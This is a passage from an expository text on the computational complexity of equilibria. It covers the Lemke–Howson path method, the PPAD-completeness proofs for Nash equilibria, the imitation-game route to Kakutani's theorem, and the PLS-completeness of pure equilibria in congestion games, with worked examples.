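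Farina notes that for a function that never increases distances, the grid needs roughly 1/ε points along each side to reach accuracy ε. An accuracy of 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about 50 binary digits to write down but requires about 2⁵⁰ points per side, or 2¹⁰⁰ in the whole grid.

An algorithm that can only run S and P, without reading their code, must in the worst case query a number of nodes proportional to the size of the graph. Roughgarden's *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves this with an opponent who makes up the graph while the algorithm runs. Whenever the algorithm queries a node, the opponent names a predecessor and a successor that haven't come up before. Each answer reveals at most three nodes, so the answers show only scattered fragments of lines, and the end could still be almost anywhere. This doesn't prove that End-of-Line is hard, because a real algorithm is given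 the code for S and P and might be able to exploit it.

### A path through a two-player game

In 1964, C. E. Lemke and J. T. Howson found a way to apply the parity argument directly to the payoffs of a two-player game. The explanation here follows von Stengel's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) and assumes that the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than actions it uses.

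Give every action of either player a label. In the coordination game the labels are rA and rB for the row player's actions and cA and cB for the column player's. A mixed strategy has the labels of

- its own player's actions that it doesn't use, and
- the other player's actions that are best replies to it.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if the two strategies together have every label. If a label is missing, a player uses the corresponding action even though it isn't a best reply, which violates Nash's criterion.

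The method needs a starting point that is not a strategy at all. For each player, add an artificial point at which the player uses no action, so that it has all of that player's own labels. In the coordination game, where a player is indifferent if the other chooses A with probability 1/3, the points with two labels are:

| Point | Labels if the row player is there | Labels if the column player is there |
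|---|---|---|
| artificial point | rA, rB | cA, cB |
| always A | rB, cA | cB, rA |
| always B | rA, cB | cA, rB |
| A with probability 1/3 | cA, cB | rA, rB |

Two points in a player's column are neighbours if they share a label, and the player can move between them while keeping that label. For example, the row player keeps the label cA while moving from "always A" to "A with probability 1/3", because A remains the column player's best reply.

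Start with both players at their artificial points. Together they have all four labels. Now choose one label to drop, say rA, and trace the path:

1. The row player gives up rA and keeps rB. The only neighbour with rB is "always A", which also has cA. Now both players have cA, and rA is missing.
2. Since cA is a duplicate, the column player can give it up and keep cB. The only neighbour with cB is "always A", which also has rA.

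The missing label is back, so the pair has all four labels and is the equilibrium (A, A). Dropping rB instead leads to (B, B) in the same way. Von Stengel shows that for any pure equilibrium, dropping the right label leads there in two steps, although the path to a mixed equilibrium can be longer.

In a larger game, the path continues as long as the newly acquired label is a duplicate. At each pair along the way, exactly one label is missing and exactly one is a duplicate. Either player could drop the duplicate, but one of these moves goes back along the path, so only the other continues it. The path cannot return to an earlier pair, because that pair would then have a third move, and it has only two. It cannot return to the artificial start either, because only one move from there drops the chosen label. There are finitely many pairs, so the path must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

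Mehta, in *NE Computation, PPAD and other TFNP classes*, puts this graph beside the graph of Sperner's triangles:

| Neighbours | Sperner's lemma | Lemke–Howson method |
|---|---|---|
| one | three-coloured triangle, or the known start | equilibrium, or the artificial start |
| two | triangle with only the colours 0 and 1 | pair with only the dropped label missing |
| none | any other triangle | any other pair |

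For two-player games, this proof of Nash's theorem doesn't rely on Brouwer's theorem, since it uses no continuous function from profiles to profiles and takes no limit. Farina, however, writes that every known proof of Nash's theorem relies on Brouwer's.

It also puts the exact search problem for two players in PPAD. The nodes are the pairs that have every label except possibly the dropped one. To find a neighbouring pair, a computer raises one variable from 0 until another falls to 0, much as the simplex method does for linear programs. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) notes that the fractions in this calculation stay short. The sign of a determinant gives the direction of each edge, as von Stengel proves, so S and P can both be fast programs. If the game is degenerate, a tiny change in the payoffs makes it nondegenerate, and the pair at the end of the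 path can be converted into an exact equilibrium of the original game.

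## Why is finding a Nash equilibrium as hard as any problem in PPAD?

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD because the existence proof turns any game into an End-of-Line graph, so a fast algorithm for End-of-Line would find equilibria quickly. But the graphs that come from games might be easier to search than other graphs. To show that they aren't, we need a translation in the other direction that builds a game from any programs S and P and recovers an end of a line from any equilibrium of that game.

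Papadimitriou conjectured in the 1990s that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and a proof took more than a decade. The input to Sperner's problem includes a program that colours the grid, and S and P can be put inside it, but the input to the equilibrium problem is only a table of numbers. In September 2005, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved the conjecture for games with four or more players. Others soon proved it for three, and within months Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two. The later journal article of the same title (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives the full proof for three players.

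The article also fills in a detail of the easier direction. The End-of-Line graph has a node for every small piece of a grid, and the nodes must have short names. If Nash's map were too steep, the grid would have to be too fine for this. Daskalakis and colleagues show that in a game with r players, n actions each and payoffs between 0 and U, changing every probability by at most δ changes the map's output by at most (1 + 2Urn(n + 1))δ. The number of grid points per side can therefore be written with only polynomially many digits.

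### From a graph to a Brouwer function

The proof of the hard direction starts by drawing the End-of-Line graph inside a square or a cube. Goldberg describes the version for a square, which uses a very fine grid of red, yellow and black points. Most points are black. A thin strip, with a red lane and a yellow lane side by side, traces each line of the graph. Every node has its own short stretch near the bottom of the square, and an arrow from u to v becomes a bridge that goes up from u's stretch, across, and down to v's. The height of the horizontal part encodes the pair (u, v), so no two bridges share a height.

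A short program can colour any grid point without colouring the others. It works out from the coordinates which u and v a bridge at that point would connect, then runs S on u and P on v. It colours the point as part of a strip only if S(u) = v and P(v) = u, which means there is an arrow from u to v.

Within a strip, no small square of the grid has corners of all three colours. Where a strip stops, black closes off both lanes and the three colours meet. They do not meet at the known start, because that strip enters from the border of the whole square, where red and yellow are already next to each other. So the places where three colours meet correspond to the solutions of End-of-Line.

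Strips can cross, and a careless crossing would make the three colours meet where no line ends. Chen and Deng reconnect the strips so that two that would have crossed turn away from each other instead. This changes which beginning is joined to which end, but it neither creates nor removes an end, and any end is a valid answer to End-of-Line. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid crossings by using a cube and four colours, because strips in three dimensions can pass around each other.

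The next step is to turn the colouring into a continuous function. The function moves red points a small distance to the right, yellow points up by the same distance, and black points left and down by that distance in each direction. Near the border between colours, it uses a weighted average of these moves. If the weights of red, yellow and black are r, y and b, the average move is proportional to (r − b, y − b). This is zero only if the three weights are equal, which can happen only where all three colours meet. An approximate fixed point therefore lets us find the end of a line.

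### Games that do arithmetic

The next step builds a game whose equilibria are approximate fixed points of this function. Every player has two actions, 0 and 1, and a player's probability of playing 1 represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of players, called gadgets, act as arithmetic gates.

The addition gadget in Daskalakis's lectures has four players. Players x and y hold the inputs, z holds the output, and w is a helper. Their probabilities of playing 1 are X, Y, Z and W.

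| Player | Payoff from playing 0 | Payoff from playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 for each of x and y that plays 1 | 1 if z plays 1 |
| z | 1 if w plays 1 | 1 if w plays 0 |

On average, w earns X + Y from playing 0 and Z from playing 1. Suppose that X + Y is at most 1. Then Z must equal X + Y in every equilibrium:

- If Z were larger than X + Y, w would always play 1. Then z would always play 0, so Z would be 0, which is not larger than X + Y.
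- If Z were smaller than X + Y, w would always play 0. Then z would always play 1, so Z would be 1, which is not smaller than X + Y.

If Z = X + Y, w is indifferent between its two actions and can play each with probability 1/2, which makes z indifferent too. For example, if X = 0.3 and Y = 0.5, then Z must be 0.8. If X + Y is more than 1, the same reasoning gives Z = 1.

The players w and z play a form of matching pennies in which w wants to match z and z wants to differ from w. The inputs x and y set the probability at which w is indifferent. The gadget gives x and y no payoffs, so it doesn't influence their choices, and z can be an input to other gadgets. Gadgets can therefore be chained into a circuit.

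Small changes to w's payoffs give other operations. If w earns X − Y on average from playing 0, then Z is X − Y, or 0 if X − Y is negative. If w earns 1 from playing 0 when x and y both play 1, and nothing otherwise, then Z is the product of X and Y. Other gadgets copy a number, multiply it by a constant or carry out a logical operation such as AND.

Comparing two numbers is harder. A player v who earns X on average from playing 1 and Y from playing 0 will play 1 if X is larger and 0 if Y is larger, but may do anything if X = Y. Daskalakis and colleagues call such a comparator brittle and show that no better one can exist. Suppose a comparator always gave 0 in a tie. Let player a use it to play 1 if b's probability of playing 1 is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and let a copying gadget make b's probability equal to a's. If their shared probability is below 1/2, a must play 1, so the probability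 would have to be 1. If it is 1/2 or more, a must play 0, so it would have to be 0. This game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. With a brittle comparator, both probabilities can be 1/2.

The circuit needs comparators because the colouring program works on binary digits. To find the first digit of a coordinate, the circuit compares the coordinate with 1/2. It then subtracts 1/2 if the digit is 1, doubles the result and repeats the process for the next digit. When the point lies on a boundary, a digit can come out as a meaningless number between 0 and 1. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore compute the function at many points in a small cluster around that point and average the results. Only a few points in the cluster can lie on a boundary, so the error is small.

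To complete the game for the square, we use two players whose probabilities are the coordinates of a point. Gadgets compute where the function sends that point, and copying gadgets feed the result back to the two players, so in any equilibrium the point must nearly equal its own image. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* describes every equilibrium as simulating the End-of-Line circuits gate by gate. To find a solution, we read off the two probabilities and look up which strip ends nearby.

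### From many players to three

This game has at least one player for every operation in the circuit. A full payoff table for N players with two actions each has N × 2ᴺ entries, far too many to write out. The game has a short description only because each player's payoff depends on the actions of just a few others. Such games are called graphical games.

To get a game with a fixed number of players, Daskalakis and colleagues let a few representatives play for everybody else. A representative of m clients has 2m actions, each naming one client and one of that client's two actions. If the representative chooses "client c plays 0" with probability p₀ and "client c plays 1" with probability p₁, then c's probability of playing 1 is p₁ / (p₀ + p₁). This turns a graph with 2ⁿ nodes into a payoff table whose size is polynomial in n.

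This works only if no representative neglects a client. The representatives therefore also play a game of matching pennies, with m choices instead of two and stakes much higher than any other payoff. In the version Goldberg describes for two representatives, they number their clients, and one of them wins a large amount M whenever both name clients with the same number, while the other tries to prevent this. In equilibrium, each must name every client with probability close to 1/m, and the small payoffs from the gadgets then determine how it splits that probability between the client's two actions.

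The multiplication gadget requires at least three representatives. Player w earns something only when x and y both play 1, but a representative can name only one client at a time. So x and y need different representatives, and w needs a third.

### Why two players are enough

Several papers leading up to the 2005 proof conjectured that two-player games have a polynomial-time algorithm. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, list reasons for this optimism. Two-player games have equilibria whose probabilities are fractions, and the step that assigns clients to representatives fails with two representatives. The paper also draws a parallel with zero-sum games. Von Neumann proved that these games have equilibria, and a finite algorithm followed more than a decade later. Half a century after the theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm for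 linear programming made the equilibria easy to compute. For general two-player games, the Lemke–Howson method had followed Nash's theorem after a similar interval, so a fast algorithm seemed due.

Chen and Deng proved instead that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete. According to Goldberg, this was possible because the circuit never has to multiply two computed numbers. Multiplying by constants is enough to simulate the colouring program, and without products of computed numbers, only two representatives are needed.

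The addition gadget shows why. Suppose one representative acts for x, y and z, and the other for w. The first representative picks each of its clients with probability about 1/m. The second then earns about (X + Y)/m from "w plays 0" and about Z/m from "w plays 1", so the comparison comes out the same way as before. This works because w's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one client, and the representative never has to name two clients at once.

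Chen and colleagues go from circuits to two-player games without using graphical games, and their theorem also covers ε-Nash equilibria when ε shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. Daskalakis and colleagues later proved the two-player result by modifying the last part of their own proof.

Two-player games can be as hard as three-player games, even though some three-player games with rational payoffs have only irrational equilibria, which two-player games with rational payoffs never do. This difference rules out an exact translation between them, but the reduction only has to turn an exact equilibrium of the two-player game into an ε-Nash equilibrium of the three-player game. It does not show that the FIXP-complete problem of getting close to an exact equilibrium reduces to two players.

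Finding a Nash equilibrium stays hard even in very simple two-player games. Chen and colleagues derive PPAD-completeness for win-lose games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1, from an earlier reduction by Abbott, Kane and Valiant. They also prove hardness for sparse games, whose payoff tables have at most ten non-zero entries in each row and column.

Newer proofs often avoid the brittle comparators by starting from the Pure-Circuit problem. Its variables can be 0, 1 or "garbage", and one of its gates has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it, and if the input is garbage, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) represents each variable by a player with two actions, much as in the addition gadget, and from there constructs two-player games. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*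 (2026) revisits the proof that Pure-Circuit is hard and shows that a restricted version suited to auctions is hard too.

### Is there a simpler proof of Nash's theorem?

In his lecture slides, Daskalakis notes that nobody has found a proof of Nash's theorem simpler than the one from Brouwer's theorem, and credits the 2005 result with showing that "no simpler proof exists". In the journal article, Daskalakis and colleagues conclude more formally that the reliance on Brouwer's theorem is inherent. Chen and colleagues likewise write that the results for three or more players show that the fixed point approach is necessary.

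The mathematical fact behind these claims is that Nash's theorem implies the approximate form of Brouwer's theorem for the functions used in the reduction, and through them the parity lemma for every End-of-Line graph. Given one of these functions, we build the corresponding game. By Nash's theorem the game has an equilibrium, from which we can read off an approximate fixed point of the function. Any proof of Nash's theorem, even one that never mentions fixed points, therefore becomes a proof of the parity lemma once we add the reduction to it.

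But this doesn't settle which proof is simpler. The journal article is 65 pages long, so a short proof of Nash's theorem might give only a very long proof of Brouwer's. Simplicity has no agreed measure here, and PPAD-completeness measures something else, whether each step of a proof corresponds to a fast computation. If PPAD contains problems that no fast algorithm can solve, which is unproved, then no proof of Nash's theorem consists entirely of such steps. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, partly because PPAD problems would be easy if P = NP and could be easy even if P ≠ NP. The main reason to believe they are hard is that End-of-Line allows arbitrary circuits, which nobody knows how to analyse quickly.

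Lemke and Howson's proof shows that Nash's theorem for two players doesn't need Brouwer's. *From Imitation Games to Kakutani* (McLennan and Tourky, 2005) quotes Robert Aumann's review, which called theirs the first algebraic proof of the two-player theorem and mentioned "a long-standing suspicion" that one must exist. The proof does use the parity lemma. The two-player problem is PPAD-complete, so unless all of PPAD is easy, every proof of even the two-player theorem must contain a step that is hard to carry out. In Lemke and Howson's proof, that step is following the path to its end.

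Other proofs could start from a stronger principle than the directed parity lemma. In Communications of the ACM, Goldberg points out that Brouwer's theorem follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, whose search problem is complete for the larger class PPA, but not the other way around. Proving Nash's theorem from Borsuk–Ulam would give a different proof, but not a simpler one. The slides' claim is defensible if it means that finding equilibria and finding approximate fixed points are equally hard, so no proof can make one easy and leave the other hard.

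### From two-player games back to fixed points

McLennan and Tourky support the equivalence with a purely mathematical argument. They start from the existence of equilibria in two-player games, which the parity argument proves, and derive Kakutani's fixed point theorem in a few pages. Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's. The argument is easiest to follow for an ordinary continuous function f on a compact convex set.

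The proof uses imitation games, in which two players, a mover and an imitator, have the same list of actions. The imitator earns 1 for choosing the same action as the mover and 0 otherwise, so in equilibrium the imitator uses only actions that the mover also uses.

The construction starts with any point x₁ of the set and its image y₁ = f(x₁). Each later stage has a list of points x₁, …, xₘ and their images y₁, …, yₘ, which define an imitation game in which each player picks a number from 1 to m. If the mover picks i and the imitator picks j, the mover's payoff is minus the squared distance between xᵢ and yⱼ. The next point, xₘ₊₁, is the average of the images, weighted by the imitator's probabilities in an equilibrium of this game.

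Expanding the squares shows that the mover's average payoff from i is minus the squared distance from xᵢ to xₘ₊₁, minus a quantity that is the same for every i. So the mover picks only the listed points closest to xₘ₊₁. The imitator uses only actions that the mover uses, so xₘ₊₁ is an average of the images of those points.

Because the set is compact, the sequence comes arbitrarily close to some point x* again and again. When it does, the nearest points on the list are also close to x*, and since f is continuous, their images and the average of those images are close to f(x*). That average is the new point, which is close to x*, so f(x*) = x*. The same argument proves Kakutani's theorem, where each point has a set of images, if yₘ is any point in the set assigned to xₘ and the last step uses the convexity of the sets.

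A small example is the function f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1. If x₁ = 0, then y₁ = 1, and the first game has only one action, so x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 0. In the second game, the mover's payoff is −1 if the players choose the same number and 0 otherwise. The imitator wants to match, so this is matching pennies again, and both players mix evenly. The next point is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, the fixed point. Applying f repeatedly from 0 would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

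McLennan and Tourky conclude that the Lemke–Howson method contains the fixed point principle in algebraic form, as well as a theorem about two-player games. Nash's 1950 proof derives equilibria in every finite game from Kakutani's fixed point theorem. Combining the two arguments extends the existence of equilibria from two players to any number, assuming no topology beyond compactness and continuity. This qualifies Farina's remark that every known proof relies on Brouwer's theorem, since the combined proof establishes a fixed point theorem instead of assuming one.

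The argument doesn't make fixed points easy to find. When the set has a fixed number of dimensions, an algorithm can solve each imitation game in time polynomial in the number of points on the list. But finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-complete even in two dimensions, so unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, the list must sometimes grow very long. Imitation games that don't come from points in such a space can themselves be hard to solve. In *Imitation games and computation* (2010), McLennan and Tourky show how to turn any two-player game into an imitation game whose equilibria correspond one to one with those of the original. Chen and Deng's theorem then implies that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when one player's only aim is to copy the other.

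## Why does a potential function guarantee a pure equilibrium, and how hard is it to find?

Rosenthal's proof that some games always have a pure equilibrium uses a number that goes down with every improving move. This number takes only finitely many values, so it can't go down forever. The proof doesn't use Brouwer's theorem or any other topology.

In these games, called congestion games, players share a set of resources, such as roads, and each strategy is a set of resources, such as the roads along one route. If k players use resource e, each suffers the delay d_e(k), and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources they use. Players can have different strategies available, as drivers with different destinations do. An improving move lowers the mover's cost, and the potential function falls instead of rising.

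### Rosenthal's potential

For a profile s, let n_e be the number of players who use resource e. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ(s) = the sum, over all resources e, of d_e(1) + d_e(2) + … + d_e(n_e).

A road with delays of 2, 3 and 5 for one, two and three users adds 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 to the potential when three drivers use it, although their total delay is 15.

Suppose that one player changes strategy and everyone else stays put.

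- Each resource that the player leaves had n_e users and loses the last term of its sum, d_e(n_e). This is the delay that the player was paying there.
- Each resource that the player joins goes from n_e to n_e + 1 users and gains the term d_e(n_e + 1). This is the delay that the player now pays there.
- Every other resource keeps the same number of users.

The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the mover's cost, even if the move also changes other players' costs. Every improving move lowers Φ, so a sequence of improving moves never returns to an earlier profile. There are finitely many profiles, so the sequence must stop, and it can stop only at a profile where no player has an improving move, which is a pure equilibrium.

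The proof requires that a resource's delay depend only on how many players use it and be the same for all of them. The delay doesn't have to grow with the number of users. Milchtaich (2013), in *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, notes that it can even be negative, in which case using the resource is a benefit.

### Three drivers on five roads

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, illustrate the idea with drivers A, B and C, who all travel from S to T through a small network of one-way roads. The delays are:

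| Road | 1 driver | 2 drivers | 3 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The three routes are SXT, SYT and SXYT. Suppose A takes SXYT, B takes SXT and C takes SYT. A shares the road from S to X with B and the road from Y to T with C, so A pays 3 + 1 + 5 = 9. B pays 3 + 2 = 5, and C pays 4 + 5 = 9. The potential is (2 + 3) + 2 + 4 + 1 + (1 + 5) = 18.

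C can do better by switching to SXT, where its cost is 5 + 3 = 8. This leaves the road from Y to T empty, so A can cut its cost from 7 to 5 by switching to SYT.

| A, B, C | Their costs | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXYT, SXT, SYT | 9, 5, 9 | 23 | 18 |
| SXYT, SXT, SXT | 7, 8, 8 | 23 | 17 |
| SYT, SXT, SXT | 5, 6, 6 | 17 | 15 |

The last profile is an equilibrium. By switching alone, A would pay 11 on SXT or 7 on SXYT, and B or C would pay 11 on SYT or 9 on SXYT. Only three of the 27 profiles are pure equilibria, and they differ only in which driver takes SYT.

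C's move saves C 1 and lowers the potential by 1, but leaves the total cost at 23, because B now pays more. Fabrikant and colleagues remark that the potential has no intuitive meaning as social welfare, but in their version of the proof, it is the sum of what the players pay if they enter the network one at a time, each paying the delays they find on entering. In the first profile, if A, B and C enter in that order, they pay 4, 5 and 9, which add up to the potential, 18. In the reverse order, C pays 5, B pays 4 and A pays 9, which also add up to 18. Since the sum doesn't depend on the order, we can always have the player who is about to move enter last. The last player pays their true cost, and what the others paid on entering doesn't depend on the last player's route. This is another way to see that the potential changes by the mover's change in cost.

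### Exact, ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials

Monderer and Shapley distinguished several kinds of potential. Stated for payoffs, with one player changing strategy at a time:

- An exact potential changes by the same amount as the mover's payoff.
- An ordinal potential rises exactly when the mover's payoff rises.
- A generalized ordinal potential rises whenever the mover's payoff rises, and may also change when the mover's payoff stays the same.

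Matching pennies has none of these, because its improving moves go round in a cycle.

Ties separate the ordinal from the generalized ordinal kind. In this game, the only improving moves go from (top, left) to (bottom, left), then to (bottom, right), then to (top, right):

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Numbering these four profiles 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives a generalized ordinal potential. The game has no ordinal potential, however. Such a function would need equal values at (top, left) and (top, right), because the column player is indifferent between them, but it would also have to rise at each of the three moves that lead from one to the other through the remaining profiles.

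Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has a generalized ordinal potential if and only if every sequence of improving moves is finite. If such a potential exists, the sequences must stop, as in Rosenthal's proof. For the converse, let the potential of a profile be the number of other profiles from which improving moves can lead to it. An improving move from s to t raises this count, because s leads to t, and so does every profile that leads to s.

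This potential exists whenever improving moves always stop, but computing it can mean searching an exponentially large set of profiles, and it doesn't help to prove that they stop. To prove that, one has to find a potential some other way. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, do this for a platform that divides a budget B among content creators. Each creator i decides whether to take part at a private cost c_i, which is less than B. If the set S of creators takes part, the platform gets value v(S), and creator i receives

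B × (v(S) − v(S without i)) / v(S).

Participant i therefore gains by joining S exactly when (1 − c_i/B) × v(S with i) is more than v(S). So as long as v(S) is positive, each improving move raises the product of v(S) and the factors (1 − c_i/B) for all participants i in S. (A second quantity, the participants' total cost, settles the case where v(S) is 0.) This product is an ordinal potential but not an exact one. A pure equilibrium may not exist if creators are instead paid by their Shapley value, which is their average contribution over all orders in which the participants could have joined. The paper gives an example with four creators that has no pure equilibrium under this rule, and six improving moves lead back to the starting point.

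*An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) likewise finds a generalized ordinal potential for a broad family of games, including two that researchers had already studied. This settles the open question of whether pure equilibria always exist in some of those games.

A game can also have a pure equilibrium without having a potential. For example, if we add a third action, "edge", to matching pennies and pay both players 2 if both choose it and −2 if only one does, then (edge, edge) is a pure equilibrium. But the four profiles that use only heads and tails still form a cycle of improving moves, so the game has no potential.

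### Which games have an exact potential

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game.

If P is an exact potential, player i's payoff minus P doesn't change when i alone changes strategy. So i's payoff at a strategy profile s is P(s) plus a term that depends only on the other players' strategies. We can produce each part with its own resources.

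The common part has one resource for every profile. A player's strategy uses every resource whose profile includes that strategy. In a two-player game with actions A and B, the resources are AA, AB, BA and BB, the row player's A uses AA and AB, and the column player's A uses AA and BA. At any profile s, the resource for s is the only one that all the players use. It gives each player P(s) when everyone uses it, and nothing otherwise.

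For the bonus, we create a resource for every player i and every combination t of the other players' strategies. Player i always uses it, and each other player uses it unless they play their strategy in t. So i is alone on it exactly when the others play t. The resource pays i the bonus for t when i is alone on it, and pays nothing when it has more users.

This construction needs at least as many resources as there are profiles, so it can turn a short description of a game with many players into an exponentially long one.

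Milchtaich strengthens the theorem by showing that the congestion game can always be played on a network where everyone travels from the same origin to the same destination, although some roads are open only to some players. The same paper also drops the assumption that players are interchangeable. If they can have different weights, so that a lorry adds more to the traffic than a car, or if the same traffic can delay them differently, every finite game is a network congestion game.

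Matching pennies shows how this can happen. Call the resources HH, HT, TH and TT, and let each player's strategies use them as above, so that the players always share exactly one. A lone user of a resource has delay 0. When both players use HH or TT, the row player's delay is 0 and the column player's is 2. On HT and TH, these delays are swapped. Each player's payoff in matching pennies is 1 minus their delay. Rosenthal's potential does not work here because d_e(2) differs between the players, so there is no single sum for a resource.

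### The lemma behind PLS

A game's profiles and improving moves form a directed graph, with a node for every profile and an arrow for every improving move. The pure equilibria are its sinks, the nodes with no outgoing arrows. A potential function ensures that the graph has no cycles, and every finite directed graph without cycles has a sink. This is because a walk that follows arrows from any node never repeats a node, so it must eventually stop at a sink.

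As in End-of-Line, short programs describe the graph. The search problem also needs a guarantee that the graph has no cycles, and the graph is exponentially large, so nobody could check this by inspecting it. David Johnson, Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis solved this in 1988 by making the value of each node part of the input. They called their class PLS, for "polynomial local search". Under the definition used in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (2026), a problem in PLS comes with three polynomial-time algorithms. The first produces a starting solution, the second computes the value of any solution, and the third returns a neighbouring solution of better value or reports that there is none. The task is to find a local optimum, a solution with no better neighbour. Every arrow leads to a better value, so there can be no cycle.

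*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes PLS as the total search problems that reduce to one problem, ITER. Its input is a program C that takes a number from 1 to 2ⁿ and returns either the same number or a larger one, with C(1) larger than 1. An arrow goes from y to C(y) whenever C(y) is larger than y, so the numbers themselves serve as the potential. A solution is a number y whose arrow leads to a number with no outgoing arrow. Asking only for a number with no outgoing arrow would make the problem trivial, because 2ⁿ would always be an answer.

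For example, suppose the nodes are the numbers from 1 to 8 and the arrows are 1 → 3, 3 → 4, 4 → 7 and 5 → 7. The solutions are 4 and 5, since both lead to 7 and no arrow leaves 7. Two arrows can enter the same node here, which can't happen in an End-of-Line graph, and the input includes no program for following arrows backwards.

The first problem that Johnson and colleagues proved PLS-complete is FLIP. Given a circuit that reads n binary digits and returns a number, the task is to find a string of digits for which no single-digit change improves that number. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) shows that FLIP is still PLS-complete if each digit of the output is determined by a single clause of four variables or their negations.

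Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is in PLS, with strategy profiles as the solutions and −Φ as their value. In a road network, a driver may have exponentially many routes, but a shortest-path algorithm can find a better one if it exists. The algorithm holds the other drivers' routes fixed, labels each road with the delay the driver would face there, and finds the quickest route.

If an exact potential isn't given, one can compute it from the payoffs. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, start from a fixed profile, switch the players one at a time to their strategies in the profile they want to evaluate, and add up the movers' payoff changes. If all three drivers in the network above take SXT, each has a cost of 11 and the potential is 21. Moving A to SYT lowers A's cost from 11 to 5, so the potential of the new profile must be 21 − 6 = 15, which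 agrees with the table. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for generalized ordinal potentials. Fabrikant and colleagues asked whether there are games whose improving moves always stop but which have no potential computable in polynomial time.

### From clauses to shared resources

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. They reduced from a problem that Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis had already proved PLS-complete. The input to that problem is a list of clauses, each with two or three variables and a positive weight. A clause is satisfied if it has at least one true variable and at least one false variable. The task is to assign true or false to each variable so that changing any single variable doesn't increase the total weight of the satisfied clauses.

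To turn this into a congestion game, we make each variable a player and give each clause c a "true" resource and a "false" resource. A player's two strategies are to use the "true" resources of all the clauses that contain its variable, or to use their "false" resources. If c has three variables and weight w, each of its resources has delay 0 for one or two users and w for three. If c has two variables, the delay is 0 for one user and w for two.

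A clause's resource causes a delay only when all the clause's variables have the same value, so each player's cost is the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses that contain their variable. Changing the variable affects only those clauses, so the player's cost falls by exactly as much as the total satisfied weight rises. A move therefore lowers the player's cost exactly when it raises the satisfied weight, and the game's pure equilibria are the local optima. Rosenthal's potential is the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses.

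A small example has three variables, x, y and z, and four clauses: {x, y, z} with weight 4, {x, z} with weight 3, {x, y} with weight 2 and {y, z} with weight 1. All three variables start as true.

| Move | x, y, z | Unsatisfied clauses | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | true, true, true | all four | 10 |
| y changes | true, false, true | {x, z} | 3 |
| x changes | false, false, true | {x, y} | 2 |
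| y changes back | false, true, true | {y, z} | 1 |

At the last profile, changing would give x a delay of 9, y a delay of 2 and z a delay of 3, so the game has reached an equilibrium. Player y changed to false and then back to true, because x's move made the old choice better again. With many variables, such reversals can happen many times, and some games have profiles that are exponentially many improving moves from any equilibrium. This requires large delays. When delays are whole numbers, each improving move lowers Φ by at least 1, so if Φ is at most a polynomial in the size of the input, the moves stop after polynomially many steps.

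If every clause has two variables, the problem is to split the nodes of a weighted graph into two groups so that moving any one node doesn't increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. This problem, local Max-Cut, is also PLS-complete, and Anagnostides and colleagues reduced it to their payment game. They make each node a creator who joins or stays out, and set the costs low enough that, in equilibrium, moving any one node to the other group can't increase the cut.

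### Why the network matters

Players in the clause game have different strategies, but Fabrikant and colleagues show that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game remains PLS-complete when all players have the same strategies. Given a game in which player i has the strategy set Sᵢ, they add a new resource eᵢ to every strategy in Sᵢ and let every player choose from all the sets. Each new resource has no delay for one user and an enormous delay for two or more. If two players choose from the same set, some other set has no player, and either of the two would gain by moving there. So in every equilibrium each set has exactly one player, and removing the new resources gives an equilibrium of the original game.

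Finding a pure equilibrium is easy if every driver can choose any route between the same origin and destination in a road network. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road e with n parallel lanes, where n is the number of drivers. Each lane has room for one driver, and the lanes have delays d_e(1), d_e(2), …, d_e(n). If delays never fall as traffic grows, k drivers on a road have the smallest total delay when they take the first k lanes, and that total is exactly what the road adds to Φ. Minimizing Φ is then a minimum-cost flow problem, which has fast algorithms.

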